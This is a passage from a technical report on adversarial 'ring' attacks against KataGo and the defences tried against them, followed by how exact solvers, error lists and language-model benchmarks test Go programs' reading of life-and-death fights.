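In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, one reader suspected that the attack pushed the disaster beyond the program's search horizon. KataGo's developer replied that the trap is only two or three moves deep and that the policy and value networks both miss it. When he changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. He thinks the network has overgeneralised, because the choice of superko rule affects almost no positions and similar shapes arise fairly often in real games where the order of moves makes them harmless.

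The constructed position shows why the order matters. Suppose the stone on A1 had been there first and White had added B1 second. The same captures would then leave White with a stone on B1 but none on A1. This position would be new, so the recapture would be legal and Black would stay dead. Just before Black captures, the stones on the board are the same in both cases, and only the history differs.

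Because the trap is shallow, search finds it more easily than it finds a ring race, and the attack does much worse at high visit counts. It still won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues consider this network superhuman. Pelrine also beat the December network by hand, but only at one visit per move. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the method requires more precision as visits increase and is hard for people to learn.

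### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In KataGo's project, Wu added new positions whenever someone found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues automated this exchange and gave the attacks a much larger share of the training. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original ring adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. **Defence.** They trained the victim further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They stopped when its win rate levelled off.
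2. **Attack.** They trained the adversary further against the new victim until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or used up its computing budget.

The 18% share is more than 200 times the 0.08% that KataGo's project started with, and Tseng and colleagues accepted that it might weaken the victim somewhat in ordinary games. They also used real games against the adversary instead of hand-picked positions. This takes more games to teach the same thing, but nobody has to know enough Go to choose the positions.

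In the defence half of each round, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained on, at 256 visits a move, and it could still beat all the earlier adversaries. However, it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary's overall strategy was very weak. It also remained easy to beat when it used almost no search.

The attacks kept succeeding too. Every adversary in the series captured rings, but the rings differed in size, position, surrounding stones and especially the group inside. The last adversary tended to use a minimal inner group. It won 42% of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits, and its training took 26% as much computing as the victim's. A person would find all these variants about equally easy to defend against.

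Three of the adversaries, from rounds five, six and eight, did poorly against the victims they trained on. If the experiment had stopped after round eight, that round's victim might have seemed fairly safe. But the ninth adversary beat every victim in the series, including those three, even at high visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three weaker adversaries had probably got stuck during training. A failed attack is therefore poor evidence that a network is safe, because the attacker may have trained badly.

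The final victim also faced an adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It started from the same early version as the gift adversary and never played the intermediate victims, yet it found another ring attack. Tseng and colleagues called it the atari adversary because it leaves many stones in atari. With less than 5% of the victim's computing, it won 81% of games at 512 visits.

According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page of sample games, this adversary first gets the victim to form bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. If the opponent plays one of those points, the owner connects at the other, so the joint is normally a strong and efficient shape. In one game the first joint appeared at move 24, and by move 102 the victim had a large ring.

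The nine rounds of extra training made the victim harder for new adversaries to beat, although they did not protect it from the adversary that had trained alongside it. The atari adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and its progress stalled after the equivalent of 1,401 days on one V100 processor. By contrast, once the original adversary could beat the undefended network at low visits, it quickly began winning at higher ones. A third attacker also learned its own kind of ring but failed when the victim searched more.

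### A network without convolution

Wu had proposed that convolution might explain why so many programs misjudge rings. The third defence in Tseng and colleagues' study replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. *Beyond the Board* explains that this kind of network processes the whole board at once, so the researchers hoped it would cope better with shapes too large for a convolutional layer to cover.

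They kept a training method similar to KataGo's. Their largest network had 16 layers and trained for the equivalent of 563 V100 days, learning only from its own games. Earlier transformer programs had learned from games played by people or convolutional programs, and could have picked up their errors.

This program was slower to train than a convolutional one and weaker with the same amount of computation. *Vision transformer* rates it just below superhuman at 32,768 visits per move, and the program won two of three games against professionals.

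Tseng and colleagues then trained the original adversary further against the transformer. The new adversary won 78% of games even at 65,536 visits. It tended to fill the board densely and leave several small groups inside the ring. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, similar to its record against ELF OpenGo. The transformer even misjudged rings on an 11×11 board, where they have to be fairly small.

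A network can also combine convolutional and transformer blocks. Ju and colleagues compared a purely convolutional network with a mixed one, which had three transformer blocks among seven convolutional ones and did better on ladders. To test both on rings, they took one position that already contained a ring from each of 24 games between KataGo and the original adversary. Each network played that adversary 30 times from each position, for a total of 720 games per network. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its games and the mixed one lost 23.9%.

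That is a large improvement, and the mixed network's somewhat better general play seems unlikely to explain all of it. It won 60.9% of its games against four older KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. But the adversary had trained against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to the mixed network. Wu's seeded networks also did very well against the original adversary, until someone trained a new adversary. Both of Ju and colleagues' networks had learned from human games, so the test doesn't show what self-play would have taught them.

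A second measurement suggests that the mixed network still doesn't judge rings reliably. Both networks predicted who would own the stones, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. A network that always answered 0, favoring neither player, would have an error of 1. The convolutional network's predictions therefore tended to favor the wrong player strongly. The mixed network was wrong much less often, or its wrong predictions were closer to 0, but on average it did no better than always answering 0. That can still save games, because a prediction near 0 gives a program a reason to use a move on the group.

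### What the failed defences rule out

The transformer's losses rule out convolution as the only cause of the ring error, but the mixed network's results suggest that the network's design still matters. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem. Their transformer was barely superhuman with a great deal of search, so it is a weaker test of the idea than a transformer as strong as KataGo would be.

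The nine rounds are evidence against a simple shortage of rings as the cause of the error. Rings had appeared in a large share of the final victim's games, and it still misjudged new ones. It lacked variety in the rings it trained on, or the ability to learn a general rule from them.

In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer argues that these are much the same. In a ring fight, the ring may have a large eye, a small one or none, and it may be solidly or loosely connected. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the ring may be racing against a group outside it. There may be a ko, approach moves or a ring within the ring. Ten such features with only two possibilities each would give 1,024 kinds of fight. Self-play explores the same variety in ordinary races fairly well, but little of what the network learns there seems to carry over to rings.

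On this view, an adversary finds one or two of the many faults more or less by chance, and then nothing pushes it to find others. The difference in shape between the atari adversary's rings and the transformer's rings is therefore weak evidence about the underlying cause, and both may be examples of one very large gap.

In Go Magic's edited interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives another example of a rule that fails on rings. Players usually judge an eye by the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls at least two of them, the eye is false, meaning the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it. The rule works because the stones around a false eye connect only through that eye. In a ring, they may also connect the other way round, through a second eye. Both eyes then look false, but the group lives. Players call this shape a two-headed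 dragon.

People also get this wrong at first. But Wu says they can usually learn the idea quickly once someone explains it, whereas a network seems to need many examples of each variation.

The suspicion that self-play causes the weakness remains untested. All three defences kept self-play as the main method of training. Even in the nine-round defence, it made up at least four games in five. Tseng and colleagues say that the shared weakness could come from self-play or from deep learning more generally. Telling these apart would require a strong Go program that had learned in some other way.

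### Three proposals

Tseng and colleagues still think that a program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks. Defending against each attack took little computing, and the programs could still resist earlier ones. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence over the nine rounds, so they propose looking for methods that need less. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which provokes errors by disturbing the values inside a network, so that nobody has to find a complete game in which they occur.

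How much this would help depends on whether the network eventually learns a general rule. If it has to learn each kind of ring separately, no collection of attacks could cover them all, because the number of kinds grows too fast. Nine rounds produced no clear sign of a general rule, but nine is few compared with the variety the developer describes.

A second proposal is to train the program from the start against varied opponents as well as copies of itself. One such method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a growing collection of strategies and trains each new one to do well against a mixture of the others. One of these strategies might discover the ring attack, and the others would then have to learn to answer it. DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, shows that a different training method can work in a very large game. Neither method has yet produced a Go program known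 to resist rings.

The third proposal is to let the victim keep learning while it is under attack. Every adversary described here trained against a fixed network, so it could repeat a winning method indefinitely. A victim that learned from its losses would remove that advantage. It might still lose the first few games, however, and a person who had learned the attack elsewhere might need only one game to beat it.

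### The networks of 2025 and 2026

Since May 2024, KataGo has begun moving to transformer networks. Version 1.16.5, released in May 2026, added experimental support for training them, and version 1.17.0, released on July 29, was the first official release that could play with them. According to KataGo's training log, the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The project uploaded the first transformers to its main training run on August 25 and began switching self-play to them. By the autumn, its highest-rated network was a transformer, and the developers believed that training problems were still limiting these networks' strength.

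The release notes and the log contain nothing about rings. The best account of how newer networks handle them is Wu's undated interview with Go Magic. He says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But he considers the fundamental problem unsolved, because liberties, eyes and kos can combine in so many ways that some large enough ring with the right details will still make the network fail.

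This fits the experiments of 2023 and 2024, but it isn't a measurement. There appears to be no published attack on a KataGo network newer than May 2024, so the 56% from that year can't serve as an estimate for the current networks. They may do much better, since they have a different design and two more years of training. But the earlier transformer also lost, so the design alone may not have solved the problem.

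KataGo's ratings can't answer the question either. They are based on more than two million games, but all of them were between KataGo networks, which may well share the error. To find out, someone would have to train a new adversary against one of the transformers for long enough that its failure to win would be meaningful evidence.

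## How do solvers and problem collections test a program's reading?

Games between KataGo networks can't reveal an error that all of them share. A test position can reveal such an error, but only if its answer is right. An answer from a strong player or another program may be wrong. Huang and Müller built their two-group test by hand, and one of its 15 positions, meant to be a win for White, was not. If the fight is small enough, a program can instead prove the answer by checking every possible defence.

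Even a proof needs an agreed definition of the result. Wolf (2009), in *A library of eyes in Go, I*, discusses the bent four in the corner. Read locally, it is a ko, but common practice treats the group as dead because the attacker can remove all the defender's ko threats before starting the ko. Two programs could both read such a position correctly and still report different results, so Wolf considers a rigorous definition necessary for comparing them.

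### Benson's criterion

Some groups are so safe that proving it takes no search. In 1976 David Benson published a way to recognise unconditionally alive groups, which the opponent can't capture even with unlimited moves in a row. For Black it works like this:

1. List Black's chains and the regions they enclose. A region is a connected area with no black stones in it, though it may contain white ones.
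2. Call a region vital to a chain if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that chain.
3. Remove every chain that has fewer than two vital regions.
4. Remove every region that borders on a removed chain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. The remaining chains are unconditionally alive.

The group from the first section, with black stones on A2, B2, C2, D2, B1 and D1, is a single chain. Its eyes at A1 and C1 are both vital to it, so it is alive.

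If White has stones on D2 and E1 instead, the black stone on D1 is cut off and has only one vital region, C1, so step 3 removes it. Step 4 then removes C1, which leaves the main chain with only A1, so the next round removes that chain too. This result is correct because White could capture D1 by playing C1 and then fill D1, leaving Black with one eye.

The criterion never classes a group as alive if the opponent can capture it, but it misses most living groups. For example, a Black group around four empty points in a row lives because Black can answer any attack, but it fails the criterion because it has only one region. Raiko (2005), in *Benson's algorithm*, notes that a game may end before the criterion proves any stones safe. The criterion's main use in testing is to determine when a search can stop.

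### Proof by search

To prove that a group lives in ordinary play, a program must find a good answer to every attacking move. Thomas Wolf's GoTools was the best program at this for 15 years, according to *Search versus Knowledge for Solving Life and Death Problems in Go* (Kishimoto and Müller, 2005).

GoTools works on fights enclosed by a wall of safe attacking stones. The defender wins by saving at least one of its crucial stones, even in a seki. Because the program can ignore everything outside the wall, it can try all the relevant moves.

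GoTools uses a large amount of Go knowledge to save time. It has rules for recognising living and dead shapes early, and it learns which moves to try first. For example, if a reply refutes a move, GoTools next tries playing on the point of that reply. It could handle positions with about 14 empty points.

Kishimoto and Müller's own solver, TsumeGo Explorer, had less Go knowledge but used a more efficient method, proof-number search. Suppose Black is trying to live and has two possible moves. White has five unexamined replies to the first and two to the second. If each reply counts as one task, the moves have proof numbers of 5 and 2, and the program examines the second move first. A position's proof number is the smallest of its moves' numbers on Black's turn, since one working move is enough, and their sum on White's turn, since Black needs an answer to every reply. The proof number estimates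 the work left to show that Black lives, and a disproof number does the same for showing that Black dies.

Explorer and GoTools both finished all 418 of the GoTools-generated test problems that didn't depend on ko. Explorer took 448 seconds in total and GoTools 1,235. On 148 problems about making a single eye, often in a large empty area, Explorer solved 142 within five minutes each and GoTools 119. Explorer's practical limit was between 22 and 29 empty points, and one position with 29 took it 750 seconds. Knowledge still helped GoTools in places. It recognised one position without any search, while Explorer had to examine 3,159 positions.

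### Errors in a 500-problem book

A solver can also check published solutions. In *Checking Life-and-Death Problems in Go. I*, Wolf and Shen (2007) describe ScanLD, a program they built on top of GoTools and ran on a collection of 500 problems co-written by a 3-dan professional. ScanLD checks every move in every printed solution for a better alternative. It follows each line to the end, because a mistake by one side can cancel an earlier mistake by the other.

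| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| ScanLD agreed with the solutions | 245 |
| Not finished within the time limit | 167 |
| Boundary hard to close | 9 |
| A wrong move changes the result to life or death | 20 |
| The book misses a ko that would avoid total defeat | 10 |
| The book is wrong about the ko threats needed | 42 |
| No wrong move, but more than one best first move | 7 |

The printed solution to Problem 33 makes a group's life depend on winning a ko, although a move at E19 saves the group outright. In Problem 181, one player misses a move at C16 that would have led to a favourable ko, and the other then misses the killing move at A19.

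ScanLD found wrong moves in 72 of the 324 problems it could check, or 22%. Wolf and Shen estimate that only 0.88% of the moves were wrong, but a typical problem has about four lines of eight moves each, so even a small error rate affects many problems. *Checking Life & Death Problems in Go II* (Shen and Wolf, 2007) discusses the results over 29 pages.

The check also revealed three bugs in GoTools. People had to review its reports, partly because ScanLD sometimes drew the wall too tightly, which made extra moves appear to work.

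According to the GoTools project's *Latest News* page, Yutae Seo, a Korean 7 dan, later helped choose 200 of 10,000 computer-generated problems and improve their solutions. The computer then checked the solutions again.

### GNU Go's list of errors

GNU Go's developers collected their test positions from games. From May 1999 they kept a numbered list of the program's errors, recording the game and move where each occurred and the versions in which they found and fixed it. A developer could load the position into a newer version and check whether the program still made the error.

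Many early entries involve the fights described in this report:

- GNU Go did not notice that it was in a capturing race and lost most of a large group. The repair came about seven months later.
- A pattern correctly identified a nakade, but another part of the program overruled it with a move that only helped the opponent live.
- GNU Go played inside a seki.
- A suicidal move at A3 lost a race that GNU Go had already won, at a cost of more than 80 points.

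One misread capture appears twice, as numbers 40 and 80, because the error returned after a repair. Rechecking old errors is meant to catch such recurrences.

Each entry depends on a developer's judgement of the right move, and the list includes only errors that somebody noticed. But unlike a proof of the correct answer, the list can show which part of the program failed, and in one entry GNU Go chose the right move for the wrong reason.

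### How a zone excludes the rest of the board

GoTools and TsumeGo Explorer need a person or a program like ScanLD to draw the problem's boundary first. Shih and colleagues describe a solver that finds the boundary during the search. It stops searching a line when the defender satisfies Benson's criterion, and marks the points that the proof depends on as the relevance zone. Any position with the same stones inside this zone therefore has the same result.

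For example, Black has stones on A2, B2, C2, D2, E2 and E1, and the four points from A1 to D1 are empty. White moves first. If White plays far away, Black answers at B1 and has two eyes, one at A1 and one at C1 and D1. The proof depends only on the ten points from A1 to E1 and A2 to E2. Any other white move outside this zone would fail for the same reason, so the solver can skip as many as 350 moves.

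The solver must still check White's four moves inside the zone. Black answers A1 or C1 with B1, and B1 or D1 with C1, making two eyes each time. The solver combines the zones from all these lines into one for the original position. It has then proved that Black lives, and no one had to specify that the rest of the board is irrelevant.

The solver can also store the stones inside a zone as a pattern. If the same pattern appears later in the search, the solver can reuse the result, even if the rest of the board is different. An ordinary table of solved positions would need the whole board to match.

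Shih and colleagues used 106 full-board problems from a dictionary of life and death by Cho Chikun, a leading professional. With five minutes per problem, the solver finished 68 with an ordinary table and 83 with the pattern table. Kishimoto and Müller's earlier method had managed 11, though they had designed it for enclosed positions. An amateur 6 dan then chose seven of the 83 solved problems for closer study:

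| Problem | Positions searched, ordinary table | Positions searched, pattern table | Point of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184,990 | 90,649 | Zone larger than necessary |
| 2 | 219,067 | 94,313 | White lives because a black move is illegal |
| 3 | 450,401 | 50,212 | A second answer, with less territory |
| 4 | 59,898 | 26,871 | A second answer missing from the book |
| 5 | 373,086 | 12,566 | Ishi-no-shita with a zigzag of stones |
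| 6 | 522,342 | 46,557 | Two ishi-no-shita sequences |
| 7 | 251,137 | 22,992 | A sacrifice of three corner stones |

In Problem 1, Black chases some white stones with unnecessary ataris, so the zone extends further than it has to. The zone in Problem 2 includes areas that the book's diagram leaves out. A person drawing the boundary by hand could easily have cut off part of the fight.

The solver's answers differ from Cho's in Problems 3 and 4, but only Problem 4 reveals an omission in Cho's answers. In Problem 3, the version with the pattern table sacrifices two stones and lives in a small area. Cho shows this move but counts it as a failure because another way of living keeps more territory, whereas the solver counts any life as a win. In Problem 4, Cho gives one difficult first move as the only answer. Both versions of the solver found another, which first gives two stones on the left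 more liberties and then attacks Black from the inside.

Because the solver proves each result, it also shows where its own neural network is wrong. Besides the two badly wrong ratings already described, the network rated a position from Problem 6 at −0.61 for Black, a likely loss, when Black was winning. In both solutions to Problem 4, it misjudged the positions after the first two moves and was correct only after the third.

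The network also misdirected the search in Problem 5. It gave the eventual winning move a probability of 13% and a slower alternative 24%. With the ordinary table, the solver ran about 300,000 simulations on the alternative. The version with the pattern table also started with the alternative, but could reuse patterns from that search when it turned to the winning move.

Shih and colleagues propose training on more examples of the rare patterns. The seven problems don't show how often the network is wrong, because they were chosen for being interesting. The 23 problems that neither version solved in five minutes may contain other errors.

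### Language models on life-and-death problems

Researchers have recently given Go problems to language models, which are trained mainly to produce text. Unlike Go engines, these models have no built-in search tree or value network for the board, so their errors are not evidence about KataGo.

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,500 life-and-death problems and used 600 of them, 200 at each of three levels. The easy ones suit players of about 11 to 15 kyu, and the hard ones suit amateurs of 5 or 6 dan. A system either chose from four first moves or had to find one on the open board. Experts and a Go engine checked the answers, but no solver proved them. For comparison, the study also tested KataGo and a plain Monte Carlo search, each limited to 200 visits or playouts. The table gives the percentage of correct first moves for some of the systems, first with four choices and then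 on the open board.

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 / 65 | 40 / 21 | 33 / 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52 / 28 | 28 / 11 | 34 / 4 |
| GLM-4.6V | 31 / 2 | 23 / 1 | 29 / 2 |
| Plain Monte Carlo search | 33 / 5 | 32 / 1 | 22 / 1 |
| KataGo | 97 / 49 | 75 / 46 | 58 / about 43 |

Guessing among four moves would score 25%, so several of the four-choice results show little skill. The open board better tests whether a model can find a move itself. Newer language models may do much better.

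KataGo's 49% on the easy open problems is surprising, especially since Gemini scored 65%. KataGo almost always picked the right move from four options, so it probably didn't misread half of these problems. More likely, it searched for the best move on the whole board and sometimes played elsewhere. Bai and colleagues noticed this behaviour in LoGos, a language model trained on KataGo's games.

They also turned each model's written reasoning into a tree of moves and scored how well it searched:

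search efficiency = 100 × [ 0.5 × (1 − W) + 0.3 × F + 0.2 × (1 − R) ]

W measures the effort a model spends on wrong first moves, F whether it considers the right move first, and R how late it considers that move. On the easy open problems, Gemini scored 46.6, Kimi 26.4 and the plain Monte Carlo search 13.1. Bai and colleagues conclude that better models find the right move early and keep working on it. But a model's written reasoning may not match its actual computation, and Gemini's written reasoning consisted only of summaries. Some failures also came from misreading coordinates or losing track of the stones rather than from poor search.

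### Recognising an atari

Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested a much simpler skill, recognizing atari. They made 1,000 pairs of positions, with the two positions in each pair differing only in the location of one stone. A certain move puts an enemy group in atari in one position but not in the other, where the group has an extra liberty. The rules of Go determine the right answer, so no expert or engine is needed.

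Chen and colleagues tested a version of LoGos that they had trained further on Go terms and commentary. The model classified the move correctly for both positions in only 14.6% of pairs, and it predicted atari for both in 58.1%. Accuracy was lower for larger threatened groups, falling from 69.8% for two stones to 58.0% for five or more. The model apparently recognised groups that looked short of liberties but did not reliably count their liberties. KataGo does not need to do this counting because it receives liberty information as input.

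Another 500 positions tested whether the model could tell when an atari is sente, meaning that the opponent has to answer it. Each position contained an atari that the opponent could safely ignore and a much better move elsewhere. The right answers come from KataGo's estimates, so they are less certain than the atari labels. The model showed a clear preference in only about 45 positions. It chose the better move in 46.7% of those, but the sample is small. The study tested a single small model, so it doesn't show how other language models would do.

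### What the tests can miss

Exact solvers work best on small fights, whereas KataGo's best-known errors involve very large groups. Relevance zones let a solver work without a closed boundary, but a fight that spreads across the board can still take too long to solve. Collections of solved problems therefore tend to leave out the positions where strong programs most need testing.

A local answer also leaves out the rest of the board. A solver may prove that a move saves a group without showing that the group is worth saving. If a program plays elsewhere, it may have misread the fight, or it may have correctly judged that another move is bigger. GNU Go's game records and the atari test use whole-board positions, but someone has to judge which move is best. A program that solves every fight separately may still mishandle two at once, as the Monte Carlo programs showed.

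The hardest gap to close in a problem collection is a pattern that nobody thought to include. The constructed ring position from the section on cyclic groups has a closed wall and only eight empty points, so a solver from 2005 could probably have proved the result. But a test designer who had no reason to suspect rings would not have added one. Trained adversaries found the pattern without being told what to look for, although they find only errors that help them beat the particular program they are trained against.
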